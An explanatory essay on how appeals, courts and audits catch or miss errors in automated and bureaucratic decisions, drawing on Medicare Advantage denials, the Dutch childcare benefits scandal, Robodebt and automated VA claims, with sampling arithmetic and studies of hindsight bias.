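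HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covered 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. In June 2024, naviHealth handled half of all requests to these insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, gives UnitedHealth's own overturn rate for nursing facility denials as 99.7%.

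These figures make the alleged 90% more plausible but do not confirm it. They cover patients waiting to enter a facility, whereas Lokken was already in one. People also appealed 18% of the nursing facility denials in the study, about 90 times the rate alleged in the lawsuit. The rate may have been higher in the study because patients waiting for admission are often still in hospital, where staff want to free the bed and know how to appeal.

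### Limited remedies under ERISA

Most Americans with private insurance get it through an employer, and the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most of those plans. Someone who wins a lawsuit over a denial under ERISA can generally recover the benefit, and sometimes legal fees, but not damages for harm caused by the delay. The law also displaces most state-law claims that might offer more. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, calls these remedies "notoriously limited".

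Juan Davila's doctor prescribed an arthritis drug, but his insurer would not pay for it. He took a cheaper one, had a severe reaction and needed hospital treatment. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that ERISA barred his claim for damages under Texas law. The Court pointed out that he could have bought the drug himself and sued for reimbursement, or asked a court for an injunction. Both options require a patient to act quickly and to have money or a lawyer.

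Limited remedies also weaken the incentive to avoid mistakes. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $1,000 treatment, and one patient in five gets the decision reversed, as in the Medicare Advantage audit. If the insurer then pays only the original $1,000, it keeps an average of $800 per wrong denial, before the cost of handling appeals. The gain would disappear only if the insurer had to pay $5,000 each time a patient won, which is Shavell's point about people who escape a lawsuit. In many large companies' plans, the employer pays the claims, so the saving goes to the employer rather than the insurer that made the decision.

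Most workers with insurance through a job are in plans that their employers fund themselves, and KFF notes that no public data exist on prior authorization in those plans. Outsiders therefore cannot measure how often appeals succeed for these workers, who also have some of the weakest remedies.

Monahan supports a proposal by the law professor Jennifer Oliva to regulate the software instead. States would require software makers to validate their products before any insurer used them and to monitor them afterwards. These requirements would not depend on patients complaining. Oliva argues that ERISA is less likely to block them because they would apply to software companies, not health plans, though she concedes that courts might disagree.

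### Are AI-written appeals raising the appeal rate?

AI can also help patients object. Fight Health Insurance, a free website, drafts an appeal letter from the patient's denial notice, and general chatbots can do the same. These tools make appeals easier to write and may help people find the relevant evidence, but they don't help people who never suspect a mistake.

The published figures do not yet show an effect of chatbots on appeal rates. In Medicare Advantage, the rate was 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use. It had been 7.5% in 2019, but KFF's figures do not show why it rose. For HealthCare.gov plans, the rate was still below 1% in 2024. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, but a later increase in appeals could have gone unrecorded because insurers do not have to publish the number of appeals in their 2025 figures.

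If AI does make appeals easier, the overturn rate may become even harder to interpret. In the earlier example, 130 of 1,000 denials were wrong, and patients appealed half of the wrong denials and 2% of the right ones. If easier appeals raised those shares to 80% and 20%, patients would win 104 appeals instead of 65, but the overturn rate would fall from 79% to 37% because many more of the appeals would be weak. An insurer could cite the lower rate as proof that its decisions had improved, even though the decisions were the same.

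## Why did appeals not stop the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Many Dutch parents appealed, whereas most wrong denials in American health insurance survive because nobody appeals them. Between 2008 and 2020, the Netherlands' highest administrative court, the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State), ruled on about 1,000 disputes over childcare allowances that officials had cut to zero. Until October 2019, it accepted the rule that had put many of these families in debt.

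The allowance dates from 2005 and covers part of working parents' childcare costs. A department of the Tax and Customs Administration (the tax office) pays it. In 2019 the department paid more than €3 billion to 656,000 parents.

### How a parent came to owe everything

Parents applied with an estimate of their childcare costs for the coming year, and the tax office paid nearly all of that amount in advance with little checking. Parents had to pay the rest, called the personal contribution, themselves. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, poor computer systems prevented the tax office from checking claims before paying them until 2011, and checks sometimes came five years later. By then the parents had spent the money on childcare and might have repeated a mistake in their claims every year.

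One of the tax office's two main ways of choosing whom to check was a risk model that scored applications by how likely they were to be wrong. The model was trained on past correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of this indicator discriminatory. Officials checked high-scoring applications by hand and could ask for more documents. A high score did not cancel benefits by itself.

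Parents also came under suspicion through investigations started by staff. In 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits, and the tax office set up a team to find organisers of fraud. When the team suspected a childcare agency, officials could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it before examining any of them individually. Managers discussed this as an "80/20" approach, assuming without any supporting figures that 80% of the parents were in the wrong. In the best-known case, CAF 11, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the agency, but officials went on treating its customers as suspects.

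Under the "all or nothing" rule, a parent lost the whole year's allowance if an official then found a missing signature or an unpaid part of the personal contribution. The legal scholar Michiel Scheltema gave a simplified example from a real ruling. A parent receives €10,000, passes all of it on to the childcare centre, and owes a personal contribution of €1,300, but can prove paying only €1,000 of that. The tax office demands the full €10,000 back. If it had reduced the allowance in proportion to the costs the parent could prove, it would have demanded about €265.

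Parents who could not repay could ask for a personal payment plan, which was based on what they could afford and normally ended after two years. The tax office refused the request if it thought the debt was probably due to intent or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. For a debt of €34,566, the amount in one of the cases that eventually changed the law, each instalment would be about €1,440. If they missed payments, the tax office could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

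Between 2012 and 2019, officials applied this label to 25,000 to 35,000 people. A random check later found it unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases where officials had not properly recorded their reasons or had not told the parent what they were, so not all of these people were necessarily innocent. But officials often applied the label because a parent had reported late that childcare had ended, which is weak evidence of fraud.

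People chose the agencies to investigate, adopted the "all or nothing" rule, examined the documents and decided who had been grossly negligent, although the scandal is often described as the work of an algorithm. Software helped to choose whom officials checked, and its use of nationality was a serious fault in itself. A memo from February 2016 proposed labelling every parent who owed more than €3,000 as grossly negligent, without any check, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. The inquiry could not establish whether anyone carried this out.

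### What happened to an appeal

Parents who disputed a decision had to object first to the tax office itself. Officials took far too long to handle objections and did not review them independently of the original decision-makers. Case workers handling the fraud team's cases thought parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith. The tax office was also legally required to give parents a second chance to supply missing documents, but it did not do so in every case until 2020.

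Parents could be made to repay the debt before their case was decided, since an objection or appeal does not normally suspend a decision under Dutch administrative law. When the tax office stopped the allowance, many parents could not pay their childminder, and the office then treated the unpaid months as a reason to reclaim the allowance for the months they had paid for. In the summer of 2019, the junior finance minister, Menno Snel, already knew that officials had wrongly treated the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters, but he let compulsory collection continue in the fraud team's other cases. It stopped in early November because parliament insisted.

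Parents could next appeal to a district court. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, notes that the tax office had apparently withheld its general instructions from the files it gave to judges. A judge with such a file would see that one parent had a missing receipt, but not that the tax office had a policy aimed at a whole group. Incomplete files cannot explain the main failure, though, because judges could see the "all or nothing" rule in every case that depended on it.

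Some district judges objected to the rule. The court in Rotterdam reduced allowances in proportion to what parents could not prove, and wrote to the Council of State to explain why. Judges from both courts discussed the letter in February 2014. The Council of State never replied to the letter or addressed the letter's arguments in later rulings, as it acknowledged in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a review of its own part in the scandal. When parents won in a district court, the tax office could appeal, and the Council of State overturned decisions that departed from its case law.

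| Ruling by the Council of State | What it meant for parents |
|---|---|
| 2011 and 2012 | Those who could prove no payments lost the whole allowance |
| 19 December 2012 | So did those who could prove most of their payments |
| 1 June 2016 | The tax office could reclaim money for no more than five years back |
| 8 June 2016 | Rounding differences no longer counted, but judges could not weigh hardship |
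| 8 March 2017 | A parent whose allowance the tax office had wrongly stopped could keep it for the earlier months |
| 24 April 2019 | A gap of €115.44 in costs of €11,891 was too small to matter |
| 23 October 2019 | The tax office had to consider partial payment and the harm done by recovery |

Appeals also made the tax office less willing to compromise. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, then the junior finance minister, wanted to ask customers of one suspect agency for only their unpaid contributions. After the ruling of 19 December, his officials told him that the law required full recovery, and he gave way. Three years earlier, the government's lawyer had advised that a proportionate reduction was possible and that the strict reading was merely "arguable". The tax office chose the strict reading, asked the courts to confirm it, and then treated their agreement as proof that it had no choice.

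### Did the law leave the judges a choice?

Judges could cite Article 26 of the act governing these benefits, under which a parent whose allowance was revised "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". Parliament had considered and rejected a hardship clause, although the Council of State's advisory division had recommended one in 2004. The government's reason was in effect that the benefits system had to run mechanically and exceptions would disrupt it. Dutch judges may not review whether an act of parliament is constitutional. A general law requires authorities to avoid disproportionate harm, but the Council of State held that the more specific benefits law took precedence.

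However, Article 26 applies only once somebody has worked out how much a parent must repay. If Scheltema's parent is still entitled to €9,735, the "entire amount" to be recovered is €265. The Childcare Act made the allowance depend on the costs of childcare but did not specify what should happen if a parent could prove only some of them. In October 2019, although the wording of the law had not changed, the Council of State read the Act as permitting a partial allowance and decided that Article 26 did not oblige the tax office to collect the whole debt.

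The tax office also argued, on practical grounds, that a milder rule would encourage parents to overstate their costs. Suppose a parent entitled to €10,000 inflates the claim by €500 and has a 10% chance of being checked. If the only consequence is repaying the €500, the parent gains €450 on average. If a check instead means losing the whole allowance, the parent loses €550 on average. This deters cheating, but an honest parent who has lost a receipt faces the same penalty. Fining parents for proven deceit would have avoided that. In 2019 the Council of State accepted that preventing overstated claims mattered, but not that it justified taking back the whole allowance.

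Political pressure also favored strictness. Members of parliament repeatedly complained that the minister responsible was too lenient, and in 2014 they voted down a request to examine how harsh the recoveries were. The Council of State's judges recalled in 2021 that the debate about misuse of public money had influenced them. Strictness had also seemed reasonable in their early cases. In one, the parents could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. Some parents had given their login details to dishonest agencies, which claimed in their name. The court devised its rule for cases like these, but kept it after the amount parents typically could not account for had shrunk to part of their personal contribution.

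These rulings drew little outside criticism. The law professor S.E. Zijlstra wrote in a paper for the 2020 inquiry that no legal publication discussed them critically before 2018. Zijlstra thought it conceivable, though not probable, that the court would have changed its reading sooner if the tax office had argued for a milder one.

The House of Representatives' 2020 inquiry concluded that the administrative courts had gone beyond what the law required and had neglected their duty to protect individuals. Van Ettekoven (2021), the president of the Council of State's judicial division, replied that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to pass legal judgment on the highest administrative court. By November 2021, after interviewing parents, lawyers and its own judges, the division had reached much the same conclusion as the inquiry. It apologised, having found that it could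 and should have changed course earlier, had settled for half measures, and had failed to give parents the protection they were entitled to expect.

How much the judges knew is disputed. The Venice Commission left open the possibility that they had been unaware of the scale of the problem. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second inquiry, by the House of Representatives, found that administrative courts had known of the devastating results and ignored them. It also held parliament and the government responsible. The Rotterdam letter supports the harsher view, as does the court's admission that it had struggled with the rule as the disproportion became clearer from 2015. The court knew at least how the rule was affecting the families whose cases it heard.

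### When the reviewer shares the premise

In the loss model, *q* was the share of errors that later review finds. Where review depends on appeals, it is the product of two shares:

q = a × r

Appeals correct a share *a* × *r* of wrong decisions, where *a* is the share that people appeal and *r* is the share of those appeals that correct the decision. In Michigan, *a* was very small. For Dutch parents who lost their entire benefit over a partial shortfall, *r* was close to zero for most of the period from 2012 to 2019. Better letters, free lawyers and shorter forms all raise *a*, but they would have done little for these parents because *r* was so low.

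A reviewer on appeal can correct a misapplied rule by comparing the decision with the rule. If the rule itself is wrong, the same comparison confirms the decision. The parent had in fact failed to prove the last €300, and each judge who upheld the demand had carefully checked it against a premise supplied by the tax office.

Prior approval would have had the same weakness, as with wage averaging in Michigan, because a second official would have applied the same rule. It might still have caught some unfounded accusations of gross negligence, since many of them had no second assessor.

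Some reviewers looked beyond the question considered on appeal and recommended compensation, but they had no power to order it. The National Ombudsman examined whether the tax office had treated 232 CAF 11 families fairly, and in August 2017 recommended compensating them. One of the tax office's own lawyers had proposed the same in a memo that March, but managers rejected the advice without telling their minister. Ministers continued to treat the affair as an isolated case until 2019, when questions from journalists and members of parliament made that impossible.

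### Finding the victims years later

By 24 December 2019, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents, whose names the tax office had on a list, had received compensation. In 2020 the government extended compensation to everyone who had been treated similarly, and expected several thousand people to qualify. By the end of 2025 it had assessed about 69,000 applications. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average is €40,400. At that average, payments to the roughly 44,000 people compensated total about €1.8 billion, not counting cancelled debts, payments to children or the cost of running the scheme.

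Deciding who qualified was difficult because the original decisions were badly documented. Many parents had kept no records of what they spent, which was how some had got into trouble originally. Officials also could not assume that a parent who had repaid a large sum was a victim, since some parents had received money they were not entitled to.

The government recognised many parents as victims because the tax office had supposedly stopped their allowance without first sending a letter inviting them to respond. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven people close to the scheme and on internal emails and memos. These sources said that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 recognised parents were not victims, and that records showed many of the 20,000 had been sent the letter.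 Officials had warned about this from the start, but those in charge blocked the use of the records. At €30,000 each, the payments to these parents would total at least €600 million.

The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this. It replied that finding out how many parents had been wrongly compensated would require reassessing every file, and that, because it assumed its records were incomplete, it had believed parents who said they received no letter. Government auditors have since found no reason to doubt the records. That makes the NRC report credible, although its figure of 20,000 still rests on unnamed sources. A letter also proves only that the parent had a chance to respond. A parent who replied and then lost a year's allowance over a small gap in the paperwork was still harmed by the "all or nothing" rule.

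The ministry accepted parents' accounts without demanding proof, so it paid many people who may not have qualified. Demanding proof would have turned away victims whose evidence had disappeared, repeating the treatment for which the ministry was apologising. A correction in 2014 would have made the choice easier, because the letters and bank statements were still fairly recent and memories were fairly fresh.

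### Children taken into care

Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed outside the home between 2015 and 2020. This figure does not show how many placements the scandal caused, because the tax office's demands fell most heavily on poor families, who are more likely to come into contact with child protection services anyway. The authorities may also have removed some of the children before their parents owed anything.

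In 2022 the office compared affected families with similar families outside the scandal and found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. This is better evidence than the raw count, but it depends on having identified the victims correctly. Suppose that 2% of similar families have a child taken into care and that the scandal raised this to 3% among its real victims. If 45% of the families counted as victims were not victims, the rate for the whole group would be 2.55%, and the measured increase would be 0.55 percentage points instead of 1. Averages also don't show what happened in a single family. A debt of €30,000 may have led one family to lose its home and then its children without visibly changing the national figures, and only that family's file could show whether it did.

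## Can case-by-case review reveal an error repeated in thousands of cases?

A reviewer who examines one file can rarely tell whether its error affects anyone else. The Dutch judges at least knew which rule they were applying, but the rule behind an automated decision may not appear in the file, and the decision often looks reasonable.

### One plausible decision at a time

Case-by-case review works well for one-off errors. If a clerk types a salary as £52,000 instead of £25,000, a reviewer who corrects the figure has solved the whole problem. But if the software misreads every payslip from one large employer, a reviewer looking at one employee's file sees the same kind of mistake. Correcting it helps that employee, while the software keeps misreading other payslips from the same employer. The reviewer could discover this by running another employee's payslip through the software, but has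 little reason to try after seeing only one wrong salary.

Prior approval has the same weakness, and dividing the work among approvers makes it worse. Suppose an agency makes 5,000 decisions a month, 50 approvers share them equally, and one fault affects 1% of them. Each approver then sees about one faulty case a month. Even if all 50 approvers spot and correct theirs, each has seen only one, and nobody knows that the agency has 50. If one affected person in ten appeals, appeals reveal only five cases a month, perhaps to five different judges.

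### How many files does an auditor need?

An auditor can take a random sample instead. If a share *p* of decisions contain the error, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an error affects a proportion *p* of decisions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the error affects 1% of decisions, 100 checks have a 63% chance of including at least one affected decision, and 300 have a 95% chance. The size of the caseload hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for a million decisions as for 20,000.

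Reviewers must also recognise the error. If they recognise it in only half the cases where it occurs, the effect on the formula is the same as halving *p*.

| Error | Chance of finding it in 100 checks | In 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects 1% of decisions, always recognised | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| Affects 1%, recognised half the time | 39% | 78% | 598 |
| Affects 0.1%, always recognised | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
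| Affects any share, never recognised | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

An auditor who finds one faulty case may still take it for an isolated error. Two might suggest a pattern, but if 1% of decisions are wrong, the auditor must check 473 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least two faulty ones, compared with 299 for at least one. A sample with no errors does not prove that the system works. At the same error rate, about one in 20 samples of 300 would contain no errors, while an agency making 500,000 decisions a year would be getting 5,000 of them wrong.

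An error confined to a small group is especially easy to miss. Suppose the software gets every decision wrong for a group that makes up one in 1,000 claimants. A general sample of 300 files has only a 26% chance of including anyone from the group, but any single file from the group would contain the error. If the software were wrong for only a tenth of the group, a sample of 29 of the group's files would have a 95% chance of including an error. It is hard to know which group to sample, but an auditor can start with people whom the rules treat differently or whose data come from an unusual source.

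Complaints can suggest where to look for a repeated error, but they are not a random sample of cases. Twenty similar complaints could mean that the error affected 20 people or 20,000. Complaints also leave out people who gain from the error or never learn of it. An agency can follow up by drawing a random sample of similar cases to estimate how many contain the error.

### Robodebt and the tribunal rulings

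Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and set out to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Many people objected, and a tribunal agreed with them. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found to be neither accurate nor lawful as the scheme used it.

Michigan averaged quarterly wages, while Robodebt divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$10,400 in a summer job would therefore appear to have earned A$400 in every fortnight of term. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

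An official checking the student's file would have found a correct income total and a correct division by 26. The error was assuming, without evidence, that earnings were steady. Averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so some files would have passed even a careful check.

People who disputed their debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why debts based on averaging were unlawful. He ruled that people did not have to supply old payslips to avoid a debt. The tribunal reached similar conclusions in many other cases. The Royal Commission counted at least 424 of them, according to a minister in a later government whose statement to parliament is quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt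 Royal Commission*.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, did not appeal Carney's decisions or the similar ones that followed. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that Carney told the inquiry the department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and continued averaging.

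Conceding individual cases cost the department little, while losing a public appeal could have ended the whole scheme. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. At that average, giving up all 424 debts would have cost less than A$1 million.

The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports a more innocent explanation from the manager of the department's appeals branch, who gave evidence that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee, though they presumably had other work. Nobody needed to read every decision to notice the problem. If the 424 rulings came over about three years, they made up roughly 1% of the tribunal's output, and a random sample of 100 decisions would have had about a two-in-three chance of including one. The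 fault would have been easy to recognise because the tribunal had explained it in writing. The manager also admitted that she had not read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

The scheme continued for 32 months after Carney's first ruling. It had already attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. By then, several people had taken their own lives while the department was pursuing them for false debts.

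Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations are meant to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. The tribunal had done its job by recognising the error and correcting it for the person who appealed, but it could not make the department apply the same reasoning to everyone else.

### Automated claims at the US veterans' department

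Staff can also notice a repeated error before anyone measures it. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, November 2026) reported that employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) were blaming mistakes that could delay or deny benefits on an automated tool that helps staff review the evidence for a claim.

Automation may not explain all of the increase in errors. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) links errors to pressure to work faster. A Democratic member of Congress said at a hearing that VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. Fewer staff with less time would probably make more mistakes even if the software were perfect, and would also catch fewer software errors.

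VA says the tool supports people and does not replace them. One of its technology officials, quoted by FedScoop, said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. The department told Congress in April 2026 that it updates the tool every six to eight weeks, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). Frequent updates can fix a fault quickly or introduce a new one, and a sample of last year's claims may reveal little about the current version.

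The department's inspector general has measured errors by sampling. The three audits in this table cover different systems. One system produced blood pressure summaries that staff used to decide disability claims, while the other two could decide a claim with nobody involved.

| What the software did | Claims sampled | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Summarised blood pressure records for staff | 60 | 47% of summaries deficient, 27% of claims wrongly decided |
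| Decided burial benefits, January 2023 to March 2024 | 150 | An estimated 83% with an error, 16% underpaid |
| Granted benefits for service-related deaths, September 2023 to August 2024 | 160 | Nearly all with a legal or procedural fault, at least 2% with a payment error |

The blood pressure results, which the VA Office of Inspector General published in 2023, show how one fault can get past many approvers. If every wrong decision followed a deficient summary, staff decided correctly in only about 12 of the 28 cases with deficient summaries. To check a summary properly, staff would have had to go back to the medical records, the work the software was supposed to save them.

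For burial benefits, the main cause was that the software had no rules to ensure it properly handled the cost of transporting a veteran's remains, as the VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* explains. The software refused some transport claims that it should have passed to a person, and some letters gave no decision on transport. It paid most burial and plot allowances correctly, so a reviewer who checked only those amounts would have found little wrong. The transport error affected about 79% of claims, so three randomly chosen files would have had a 99% chance of including at least one, though the reviewer would still have had to notice what was missing. VA had acted on both of the auditors' recommendations by September 2025.

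The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found at least one fault in about 8,000 of an estimated 8,100 grants of death benefits. The number depends heavily on what counts as an error. Most of the survivors were entitled to their benefits, but the decisions or letters did not list all the evidence or state the findings in the survivor's favour, as the law requires. Some faults were as minor as listing information in the wrong order on an internal form. The auditors estimated that at least 190 grants involved improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total, or about $14,000 each. According to Task & Purpose, the system took two days in one case to approve $22,692 that it should not have granted.

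The auditors drew 80 of their 160 cases from deaths involving high blood pressure, because early tests had suggested a higher risk of error there. Sampling heavily from a small group can reveal an error confined to that group. VA objected that the auditors had treated these claims as more prone to error. The auditors replied that they had only tested that possibility, not concluded it, and that VA's own quality staff had agreed with their findings of error.

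VA's quality reviewers had been checking automated claims too, but their checklist covered whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. It did not cover whether the letter met the legal requirements, so a reviewer could have used it on all 8,100 grants without recording the most common fault, as in the last row of the sampling table.

An analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, a month before VA began phasing in the software. The responsible office closed the report within the month, believing that the decision and the letter together listed enough. Its staff did not accept that the lists were inadequate until March 2025. That month VA also dropped its requirement for a full written explanation in survivors' cases, which removed one type of fault from the count without changing the decisions. The auditors found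 similar errors in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025.

VA agreed to revise the checklist but disagreed that automated and manual claims needed identical checklists. On 8 July 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General closed the checklist recommendation, but it still lists the recommendation to fix the automation as open.

### Does quality assurance work better?

Legal scholars have long debated whether agencies that decide huge numbers of cases should rely on individual hearings. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could stop someone's welfare payments, partly on the theory that hearing rights would make decisions more accurate. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020) that agencies adopted court-like procedures for millions of cases and still struggled to decide them accurately.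 The alternative is quality assurance, in which an agency checks samples of its own work and uses the results to improve the rest.

The same researchers tested a programme of this kind at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals against VA decisions. Between 2003 and 2016, staff lawyers checked a random 5% of the judges' draft decisions and told the judge about any legal errors they found before the board issued the decision. Because the cases were chosen at random, the checked and unchecked cases should otherwise have been alike. Across nearly 600,000 cases, the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a higher court reversed the board.

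The researchers concluded that the programme's design was probably to blame. The board used the programme to report how accurate its decisions were, so recording more errors made the board look worse. This gave the lawyers a reason to overlook errors they were supposed to correct. VA's narrow checklist could mislead managers in a similar way, whatever the reason for its design.

This comparison could understate the benefit of review if a lawyer's note taught a judge to avoid a mistake in later cases, because the unchecked decisions would improve too. But large gains from such learning should have reduced reversals in both groups over time. The experiment is good evidence against checking drafts one at a time to meet an accuracy target, but it does not test the effect of finding a common cause of errors and changing the rule.

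Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) make a related argument about American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They think due process should cover the systems courts use to keep large numbers of decisions accurate, as well as the rights of people who are able to exercise them.

### Reopening every affected case

A later reviewer can see patterns across thousands of finished cases that an approver looking at a single file cannot, as HMRC's trouble with Northern Ireland showed. Organisations can reduce this disadvantage of prior approval by recording why approvers reject decisions and looking for repeated reasons.

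Later review can reveal a repeated error only if somebody pools the results. Michigan's tally of the reasons for one group of reversals, for example, showed that 72% involved wage averaging. An agency can also count successful appeals by the rule involved and sample similar cases that nobody appealed. Ongoing monitoring of reversals can help detect repeated errors if staff record the reason for each reversal in a consistent form.

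Once an agency finds the cause, it has to stop the software from repeating the error and then correct past decisions, including those that nobody disputed. Correcting past decisions is much easier if the agency has recorded which software version and rules produced each one. Otherwise, staff may have to reopen every file to find the affected decisions.

Reopening cases can also hurt people who gained from a mistake. If VA identified its improper payments and asked a survivor to return $14,000, the survivor could face hardship through no fault of their own. VA could instead stop any continuing overpayments, let people keep past ones, and pay anyone it had underpaid the full amount owed.

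Courts can sometimes force an agency to act for a whole group. In August 2018 the US Veterans Court recognised that it could hear class actions over systemwide problems at VA, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* reports that VA has since been preparing to settle a class action over thousands of appeals that it allegedly closed by mistake because of a computer error. Some of these veterans had appealed and heard nothing back, because the kind of error that an appeal might expose had stopped the appeal itself.

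Australia's government cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion of Robodebt debts and paid A$112 million in an earlier settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. With legal and administrative costs, the total is more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people are due to share the new compensation, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, an average of A$3,800 each.

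The new compensation again depends on people coming forward. The authorities sent notices in November 2025 by post, email, text message or online account, and only people who registered by 15 May 2026 can receive anything. Registration helps administrators assess individual losses, but someone who missed the notice gets nothing even if the government already knows their debt was unlawful. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eleven years after Carney's first ruling.

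## Does knowing how a case turned out distort its review?

A later reviewer usually knows how a case turned out, which nobody approving the decision beforehand can know. Knowing the outcome helps the reviewer decide whether to reverse the decision. It is a less reliable guide to whether someone made the decision carelessly, because outcomes also depend on luck.

Suppose purchasing software proposes a £20,000 payment to a new supplier and an employee approves it. Based on the information in the file, the chance of fraud is 2%. The supplier turns out to be fake. A reviewer who now thinks the employee should have seen a 20% chance shows *hindsight bias*, which means judging an event to have been more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Another reviewer might accept the 2% figure and still rate the approval lower than if the supplier had been genuine. This is *outcome bias*, which means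 judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time.

### The original experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) tested hindsight bias on students in Israel. The students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one outcome as the true one. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four received a false ending.

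Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who also read that Britain had won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, 80 students were told the outcome but asked to answer as if they didn't know it, and their estimates were still 9.2 points higher.

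The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that Britain had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after defeats than did students who believed the Gurkas had won. The same can happen when a reviewer looks for warning signs in a file. The 97 emails that Knight Capital's systems sent before its trading failure look like an obvious warning now, but judging the staff fairly would depend on how many other automatic emails they received that morning.

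In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated outcome bias by telling people the exact risks. In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart bypass for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

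In a later experiment with gambles for money, students thought better of someone for turning down the riskier of two options if they learned that option would have lost.

Knowing the outcome also affects specialists judging work in their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

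Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students to judge whether a city should pay a drawbridge operator through the winter to prevent a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Some participants acted as a planning committee before any flood, and 6 of 25 (24%) voted to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors after a flood, and 15 of 26 (58%) held the city liable for not hiring one.

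Most of the jurors would therefore have found against a city that followed the committee's majority. Part of the gap may have come from the setting, because a trial encourages people to assign blame. The jurors also had no instructions about the burden of proof, and such instructions might have made them more reluctant to find against the city.

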